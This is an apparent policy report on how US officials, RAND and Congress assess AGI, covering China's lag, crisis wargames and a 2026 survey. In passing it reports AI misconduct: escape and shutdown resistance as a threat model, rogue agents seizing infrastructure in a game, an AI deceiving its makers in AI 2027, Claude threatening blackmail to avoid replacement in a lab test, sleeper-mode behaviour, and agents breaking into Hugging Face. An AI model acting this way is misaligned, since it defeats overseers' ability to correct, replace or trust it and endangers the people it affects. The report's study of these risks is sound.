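Private analysts have been more open. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that both governments almost certainly see leading the race to AGI as critical to their security. Members of Congress also get much of their information on the subject from industry. After an unclassified briefing by outside experts, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee warned that frontier laboratories might soon build AI that improves itself.

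### How far behind is China?

The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, described Chinese progress on language and reasoning models as narrowing the gap with the leading American ones. Officials can get a numerical estimate of that gap from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition.

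That November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models. It also saw growing depth in the Chinese AI industry. CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

The method comes from exam marking. CAISI's statisticians treat each AI model as a student and each task as a question, and assume that the probability of success is

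*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. They fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looked for the date at which the best American model had the same ability as V4. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, the best American model it tested, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

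DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's. V4 averaged 96 percent on three mathematics contests, close to GPT-5.5's 98 percent, but scored 44 percent on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and developers could not train on the unpublished questions. But NIST also describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership. A single measure of ability also does not show that V4 was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

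Other estimates use percentages and suggest a much closer contest. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

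These figures do not necessarily conflict. A gap in test scores shrinks as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the follower still takes eight months to reach each new level. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. All these comparisons rely on released models, so the measured gap can differ from the real one if a company holds back its best system.

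For some decisions, officials need to know what Chinese AI systems can do, rather than how far they trail American ones. A better American model does not by itself help a hospital whose computers are under attack. CNAS (2026) argued that officials should ask about both, and wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. That would be a heavy workload, since *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of capable Chinese developers.

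Testers can only begin once a model is released, so earlier warning has to come from the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence already had an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology when R1 appeared. The Cipher Brief proposed turning it into a larger centre with power to plan intelligence collection and deal with companies, and also called for a regular public assessment of coming technologies. A presidential memorandum orders the agencies to give foreign AI more priority, and a separate proposal would create an analytical cell in the Pentagon. But Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies still had not kept up with Chinese technology theft. None of the estimates above accounts for the theft of a model's weights.

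## RAND and other think tanks that advise officials on AGI

DeepSeek came up again in March 2025, when a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity questioned three witnesses about AI. Two worked for companies that sell AI to governments. The third, Jim Mitre, directed research on global risks at RAND. RAND's analysts shaped American nuclear strategy in the 1950s, and it now has a centre for the geopolitics of AGI. Mitre cited DeepSeek as the kind of surprise officials should expect while they have no regular way of talking to the people who build AI.

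The testimony condensed *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a paper that Mitre had published a month earlier with a colleague, Joel Predd. The paper described AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", and "a wide variety" is a looser standard than "most". Mitre conceded that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive, but thought it plausible enough to plan for. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

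### The five problems

The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back through its own networks. The phrase echoes Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who called a nuclear attack that disarms the enemy a "splendid" first strike. The cyber version would be less decisive, since the victim may still have its missiles. But Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, gives a reason to take it seriously in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026). Known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and he argues that the main constraint has been a shortage of human experts, which AI eases.

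Second, AGI could change the balance of power as armed forces adopt it. Mitre expected it to affect several old military contests, including the one between hiders and finders. AI that can search every satellite image and sonar recording might expose submarines and mobile missile launchers, while AI that runs thousands of convincing decoys would help to conceal them. AGI could also change whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether centralised or delegated command works better.

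Third, AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", guiding a non-expert through making a dangerous weapon. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but pointed out that AI agents may carry out some of the steps themselves.

The fourth problem is that AGI might act independently. A system that programs well might break out of the computers it runs on, pursue goals its designers never intended and, in the extreme case, resist attempts to switch it off.

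Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause a war before anyone has built it. Governments will act on what they think a rival's AI can do, so Mitre thought perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology. This applies Robert Jervis's argument about misjudging rivals to a weapon that may not exist.

Progress on one of these problems can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June. For example, a government that hurries to find a wonder weapon gives its rivals more reason to fear it, and one that slows down to keep its AI under control may lose its lead.

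### Three requests to the Senate

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, said that the United States could not slow down and asked how it could continue without losing sight of the dangers. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Mitre replied that national security staff should understand the current state of the technology, since private companies are developing it. He wanted the government to look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, by giving operators enough computing power to experiment. He also wanted it to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

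These requests are modest compared with Gladstone's proposed licensing agency or the USCC's proposed crash programme. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about guardrails, Mitre recommended testing new models' ability to hack and design bioweapons, and left regulation to the government. He was more critical of the Pentagon, which in his view mainly lacked any effort to anticipate where AI might be in two to five years.

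The second request is hard to reconcile with the fifth problem. If American officers start searching for a wonder weapon, a Chinese analyst who learns of it will probably recommend that China do the same. Mitre could reply that a government that does not search will be unable to recognise such a weapon when someone else has it, but he did not say how to search without alarming a rival.

### Playing through an AGI crisis

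RAND's main method for contingency planning is the crisis game. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of them. In a typical two-hour game, ten to sixteen players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. Rich Girven, who works on the games, says their purpose is preparedness, since nobody can use them to predict what will happen.

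*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game. The game opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread worldwide, have begun taking over factories and do not communicate.

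In the first round, the players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against Beijing and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess would be very damaging. The players found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

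In every run, once players knew about the agents, they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some wanted civilians to smash dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash machines needed for recovery. When players asked which infrastructure to unplug first, the best guide they had was the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

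Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, probably with help from the laboratories. They said it also needs backups for critical infrastructure, a plan for shutting down compromised machines, and a private channel to Beijing set up before a crisis. RAND's 2024 assessment had left out emergency response to AI because the subject was too vague. The game's designers avoided this problem by choosing one path to disaster and asking what officials would lack.

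The game is weaker evidence of how officials would behave. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the last run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and similar bodies. The designers chose the loss-of-control story and revealed the culprit after a week, so the game cannot show whether agents could spread that far or how long investigators would need to identify them. Players could also ask for any capability they liked without paying for it. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of these capabilities to see whether they help.

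A second game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), tests the asset frame. Players learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Then a leading American company asks for government support, saying its model has reached AGI. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about humanity as a whole were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. They had no good way to check the company's claim, on which everything else depended.

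The largest published series of games concerned the malicious mentor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 players in total, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to make similar weapons. The players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak.

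### RAND's later work on AGI and loss of control

RAND researchers have since tried to work out what a government should do without knowing when AGI will arrive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. This would partly involve making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter fast-changing enemy systems. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that achieving this requires enough stability among rival powers. Both papers put stability ahead of gaining a lead, a clear break with the USCC's 2024 proposal.

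In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called for stronger safety cultures among developers and governments, and for systems that are secure by design. RAND then ran exercises in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that governments in the simulated crisis knew only what the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help. The researchers suggest that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information.

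*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows the intelligence practice of "indications and warning", in which analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest that an attack is coming.

### A memo to the president and a meeting at the Capitol

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo to the president from January 2025, has a very different tone from Mitre's testimony. It calls for several parallel "moonshots", on the theory that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can support more than one attempt. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general. The National Security Council would also prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn against the United States, similar to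 the sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The agencies that track chemical, biological and radiological weapons would track AGI too.

The memo's defensive measures deal with theft, sabotage and rival states, but not with an American system that escapes its own developers, which was Mitre's fourth problem. For its claim that the "next level of AGI" would arrive in 2025, the memo cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by the project's own president, Ylli Bajraktari. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the memo uses a scale on which the chatbots of 2023 already counted as the lowest level of AGI.

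In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol under rules that forbid naming who said what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the discussion. Speakers offered rival definitions of AGI, including "deception machines" that keep governments permanently confused and systems that "automate the process of automation". They were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, and several thought that competition between companies was driving the race more than competition between states.

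The Federation's policy options, which were close to Mitre's requests, included independent testing, wargames and secure channels for companies to report incidents. The Federation also suggested a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from across the government. The Future of Life Institute, which has strong views, sponsored the meeting, and the two legislators the Federation names, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, are Democrats. The agreement the Federation describes may therefore partly reflect who chose to attend. But RAND staff also took part, and *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian workshop held that spring, likewise urged governments to prepare for AGI within five years as one possibility among several.

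### How the ideas reach officials

Contracts are the most formal channel. The Pentagon and other departments pay RAND for research, as the Department of Homeland Security did for the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment. But RAND started the AGI games on its own initiative and paid for them with gifts and its own income, so its researchers could choose a question that no agency had yet asked.

Testimony puts an argument on the record and in front of the people who write defence laws. Articles reach officials who do not read research reports. For example, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), published in *Foreign Affairs*, reminded readers that the attacks of September 2001 and the Arab uprisings had overturned presidents' plans, and urged leaders to prepare for an AI crisis with such shocks in mind. Games are a form of persuasion as well as research, and they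 may have a deeper effect, because an official who has spent two hours failing to stop a rogue AI is likely to remember it.

People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Jason Matheny worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before moving to RAND, and Sulmeyer came from the Pentagon. The companies hire people with similar backgrounds. One of the two industry witnesses at Mitre's hearing had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre while serving as a marine, and the other had served on the Joint Staff. Fellowships place outside specialists in congressional offices and agencies that cannot afford to hire them.

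It is hard to show that any of this changed a decision. Nine months after Mitre testified, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its committee on advanced AI. Mitre had recommended that kind of planning, but so had many others.

### The dispute over philanthropic money

Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn among their donors. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

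In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December, it reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics said the money drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination, and that licensing rules could protect the leading AI companies from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' advice. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings or recommendations, and it cites its peer review and funding disclosures.

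These replies answer the charge that donors buy conclusions, but a donor can also shape a debate by choosing which questions to fund. The government paid for the 2024 assessment in which RAND researchers were dismissive of an AI takeover, while philanthropists helped pay for the game in which one takes place, and few officials will ask who funded that scenario. The different treatment of a takeover may be due to a year of progress in AI, or to the purpose of a game, which is to explore an event without judging how likely it is.

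RAND's publications do not all take the same position, which weakens the critics' case. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, had Mitre and Michael Horowitz, a leading sceptic, among its editors. Without philanthropy, AI companies would also provide a larger share of the advice officials receive. They supplied two of the three witnesses in March 2025, and both urged the Pentagon to buy AI faster.

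### The case for adoption over AGI

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024, set out the opposing view with Lauren Kahn in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025). They argued that by chasing superintelligence, the United States risks losing the competition that matters, which is to put existing AI to use across the economy and the armed forces. In their view, AGI has no agreed definition, so a government cannot tell how close it is to AGI or when it has won, and officials meanwhile neglect the dull work on data, training and procurement.

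The argument has good historical support. In a 2010 book, Horowitz showed that new military technology favours countries that can afford it and can reorganise around it. For example, Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan used them far more effectively. Mitre accepted the point and cited the book for the claim that adoption matters more than being first. A February 2026 paper from OpenAI similarly argued that broad technological and economic change has often influenced the balance of power more than any particular weapon.

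Lindsay added that AI cannot take over the whole military decision cycle. Sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to decide what they value and what is worth fighting for. Lindsay worried more about ordinary failures, such as officers who can no longer think without AI, or leaders who start a long war because they expect AI to win it quickly.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. CAISI estimated that China lagged the United States by eight months. The Pentagon seldom buys and fields a major system that quickly, so much of the lead would be gone before American forces had learned to use the better model. Researchers at RAND have also moved towards the sceptics' view. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI. In a podcast from RAND (2026),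 Michael Mazarr suggested that the countries that cope best with AI's social shocks may gain the most.

The adoption argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A small unit could use an AI that hacks as well as the best experts without the whole army having to reorganise, so a lead of a few months might be enough to do serious damage. This would matter most if Sulmeyer is right that the shortage of experts has been the main constraint on cyberattacks.

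The argument also bears little on Mitre's third and fourth problems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any army having to adopt anything first. The agents did not need to be AGI by anyone's definition, or to have values in Lindsay's sense. Mitre and Predd acknowledge in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, but officials can plan for an AI system that breaks into other people's computers without settling that question.

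## What officials and legislators have said about AGI since 2023

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI was plausible enough to plan for. The same month, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that systems fitting the description of AGI would arrive in the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency.

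Statements like this often combine three claims: that AGI is near, that it would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that it could escape human control. An official can believe any of them without the others. One who believes only that AGI is near might start by preparing for job losses. Officials have a reason to race to build AGI first if they think it would be decisive, and a reason to slow down if they think it could escape control.

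### Ben Buchanan's forecast

In Klein's interview *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan was less certain than the title suggests. He disliked the term AGI, which he defined as a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do. He was not sure such a system would exist within four years, but he expected something close to it, with remarkable breadth and better-than-human ability in some fields.

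His main evidence was "trend lines that looked very clear" from inside the White House. He didn't say which ones, but he may have meant that AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power. But these trends are in how well models predict text or pass tests, and a forecaster still has to assume that a model with high enough scores can do a whole job. Klein's own evidence was that an OpenAI research tool had written him a report in minutes that matched the typical work his staff produced in days, and that software firms expected AI to write most code by the end of 2026. The forecast about code has come true at the leading laboratories. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but saw almost no chance of it within two or three years.

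Buchanan thought it fundamental to national security that the United States lead in AI, but his examples fell short of a decisive advantage. They were better hacking, better defence against hacking, and software to search the satellite images that the government has too few people to examine. He said even less about control, and never described how a system might escape. When Klein compared AGI to an ally that nobody understands, Buchanan shared the discomfort and replied that limits on chip exports gave the United States a lead it could use for safety.

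Buchanan acknowledged that the government had prepared little. It had restricted chip exports, set up an AI Safety Institute that tested models with the companies' consent, held one round of talks with China in Geneva, and ordered agencies to speed up construction of data centres and power plants. It had also required the top laboratories to share their safety test results, which some chief executives said took one employee a single day. The administration offered to help the laboratories protect their models from theft only in October 2024, three months before it left office. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists about job losses but treated the question as an intellectual exercise, because any real response would have needed Congress.

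Klein complained that people who predict the most transformative technology in history become vague when he asks what to do about it. Buchanan answered that officials can see a technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. That is a fair defense of not having detailed rules, but a government can prepare options for an emergency without knowing when it will happen. An administration that expected something like AGI within one presidential term but left its successor no options for responding to mass unemployment either did not firmly believe this or could not get the rest of the government to act on it.

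### Jake Sullivan's planning assumption

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser throughout Biden's presidency. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, in 2022 he assembled officials from across the government to plan for an AI arms race with China, and one possibility they considered was the arrival of AGI. He said little about this in public until the end of his term. At a press briefing on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. He named the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

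A few days later he called Axios, and *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could go dramatically wrong. He listed widespread access to lethal weapons, mass job losses and a flood of misinformation, all of which result from how people use AI. He added that he was "not an AI doomer".

He gave a fuller account that summer on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said policymakers had to plan for the distinct possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, but he did not regard it as certain even by 2030, because very able people disagreed. He expected it to transform everything from warfare to the economy if it came. He set aside the question of whether superintelligence might end in catastrophe as "too imponderable at the moment". When the host pressed him, he said he did take the risk seriously, but that working on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks would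 build the skills to deal with it later.

The host replied that this approach depends on having enough time. By working on cyberattacks, a government would gain testers, contacts at the laboratories and experience of emergencies, which would help if a system escaped. This work would not solve alignment, and if AI began improving itself in 2027, as some researchers feared, there would be little time to solve it. By January 2026, Sullivan was putting more weight on cooperation, arguing in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that it was too risky for either country to race ahead without talking to the other about the gravest dangers.

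### Congress, from jobs to rogue AI

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, shifted his emphasis from jobs to the dangers of AI as smart as people. At a hearing in May 2023, he quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. By September 2024, Blumenthal was warning that such AI could deceive people and have "a mind of its own" in war, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records.

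Blumenthal told his colleagues that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. His witnesses were more careful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that many people at the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, while some believed it could be one to three years away. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, thought three years was plausible. Blumenthal had cited the short end of the range, which helped his case for a licensing law, although TIME noted that he also called the timing "the 64 billion dollar question". A year later he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill to create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control.

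In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and called that army a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He was working on a bill to require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people, and he wanted no AI released, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe.

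Ritchie Torres, also a Democrat, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, but did not address whether that country could control what it had built. He wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether such a failure in any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. If it could, winning a race against China would not make Americans safe. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

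Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon depend on the same idea. Moran asked what red line the Chinese must not cross, and Mark Beall, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, answered that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors. Moran agreed. An American laboratory could cross that line first, but Moran had asked about China, and he finished by saying that the United States had to win the race.

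*Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling the hearing the most AGI-serious discussion in the history of Congress. He may be right, but only four of the fourteen members who spoke mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name. The others asked about chips, electricity, jobs and state laws. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down.

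### The Trump administration

Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, was the most guarded. He told The Washington Times (2025) in July that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, but that it could be "a true game changer, if it emerges". He expected it to matter most in hacking, cyber defence and drone warfare. He said the CIA aimed to avoid being surprised, and described a race with China to build, protect and govern AI. In the published interview, he did not raise the possibility of AGI escaping control.

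Others in the administration rejected the idea that AGI was near. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found less of an advance than they had expected, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one company's AI would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models had similar capabilities and still needed people to direct them. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction. Sacks had a good argument against a decisive lead, at least at that time, but it was weaker evidence about control, since several companies with similar models could each lose control of one.

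Vice President JD Vance complained in Paris in February 2025 that conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". But that May, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not dismiss that risk, but he worried more about China getting ahead. He said he didn't know whether the government could pause, because China might not, and Americans could then end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

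In April 2026 Vance held a conference call with the heads of the leading AI companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that a new Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself prompted the call, and that Vance told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." He was particularly worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. His tone had changed markedly since Paris, but he was responding to the possible misuse of an existing model, so the call does not show that he had come to expect AGI. In May he praised Pope Leo's letter on AI, calling parts of it "very profound" according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). This is even weaker evidence, because a Catholic politician was unlikely to criticize the pope's letter.

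### Briefings, essays and demonstrations

The laboratories' own warnings probably did most to persuade Biden's officials. Buchanan said the companies told him that AI was coming much sooner than the government thought and that the government should get ready, but seldom lobbied him for a particular policy. Sullivan met the heads of all the frontier laboratories, along with investors, academics and sceptics, and said demonstrations early in his time in office affected him more than descriptions had.

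Two essays presented this message as a story that busy officials could follow. *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made all three claims. Aschenbrenner added up the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms, and expected AI to improve by 2027 about as much as it had between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-4. AI would then be able to do AI research, and hundreds of millions of copies could make a decade of progress in a year. This would give the leading country a decisive military advantage if it could keep the resulting systems under control. He predicted that the government would end up running the project.

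*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. China steals a model from the leading American AI company, the Americans speed up in response, and the company's AI begins to deceive its makers. In one ending officials slow down and keep control, and in the other AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario was well suited to national security readers because its turning points are decisions by a president and his advisers.

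Direct evidence shows that officials read *AI 2027*. Sullivan said that he shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible and others were more doubtful. Vance read it too, as Axios noted in *First look* (2026), a report on the same group's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither man publicly adopted its forecast. The paper seems mainly to have given them a specific scenario to test on experts. The influence of *Situational Awareness* is harder to trace. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024, and the USCC called for an AGI programme two months later, but the commissioners could have reached that idea without it.

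Klein was struck that person after person had independently told him AGI was close, but they may have been less independent than they seemed. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jack Clark of Anthropic had all worked at OpenAI, and Toner had sat on its board. Clark told the House committee in June 2025 that "powerful AI" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. These people knew the technology well, and several had given up money or influence to speak. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had learned about AI in different places. Legislators also heard the trend-line argument from outside the laboratories. Defense One (2025) reported that the economist Samuel Hammond told the House Oversight Committee in September 2025 that current trends supported the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old prediction of human-level AI by 2029.

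Officials used AI themselves less than one might expect. Sullivan became an avid user only after leaving office, which he blamed on legal limits and slow government habits. Buchanan told Klein that the White House had not used an AI model to draft options for dealing with job losses, because officials still had to work out the rules for government use.

A laboratory experiment had more effect on Congress's thinking about control of AI than any forecast. Anthropic had placed its model Claude in a fictional company, where it read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the House committee that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in real use. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could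 turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", changing its behaviour after six months. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better after Clark answered that it could, and that such behaviour is so hard to find that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a model for it.

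### Public words and private belief

According to Axios reporters who had spoken to them, Biden's officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs in public, but in background conversations they brought every subject back to keeping China from getting ahead. The gist was that "nothing else matters". If this is right, people who relied on the administration's speeches would have overestimated its concern with safety. However, the reporters were summarising many conversations from memory, and officials who want sympathetic coverage of export controls have a reason to stress China.

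Private remarks are also hard to verify afterwards. The investor Marc Andreessen said that senior White House staff told him in May 2024 that they would let only two or three large AI companies exist and would control them directly. Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once, pointed to the administration's record of promoting competition. Sullivan remembered a conversation with Andreessen that had a very different tone.

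Officials tend to speak most freely just before or after they leave office. They no longer have to defend a policy, though they may want credit for foresight or a job in the field. Sullivan told Axios that he hoped to work on AI in the private sector. His 2022 exercise is better evidence than his later interviews that he took AGI seriously while in office, because it required senior officials' time and had no public audience. But the public knows about the exercise mainly from Sullivan, who described it more than three years later.

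## A 2026 survey of national security practitioners

Officials who avoid discussing AGI on the record may speak more frankly when they can't be identified. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, confidentially asked national security practitioners more than 70 questions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the results that September. The typical respondent expected AGI by 2032 and saw a one-in-three chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed much more about how bad that would be and how much risk the country should take.

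### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey report, as saying that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

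The institute recruited through professional networks, so most respondents already worked on AI. More than 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Fifty-five percent had expertise in technology or technology policy, compared with 16 percent in intelligence. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the establishment's AI specialists believe than of what the whole establishment believes.

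A random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The survey's respondents chose to take part, so that calculation doesn't apply to them, and the real error could be larger. A three-point gap between two answers is a difference of about three people.

### When they expect AGI

The questionnaire covered "AGI-like systems", which the report defines as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires AI to match humans only at most cognitive work. Each respondent gave the dates by which they thought AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving.

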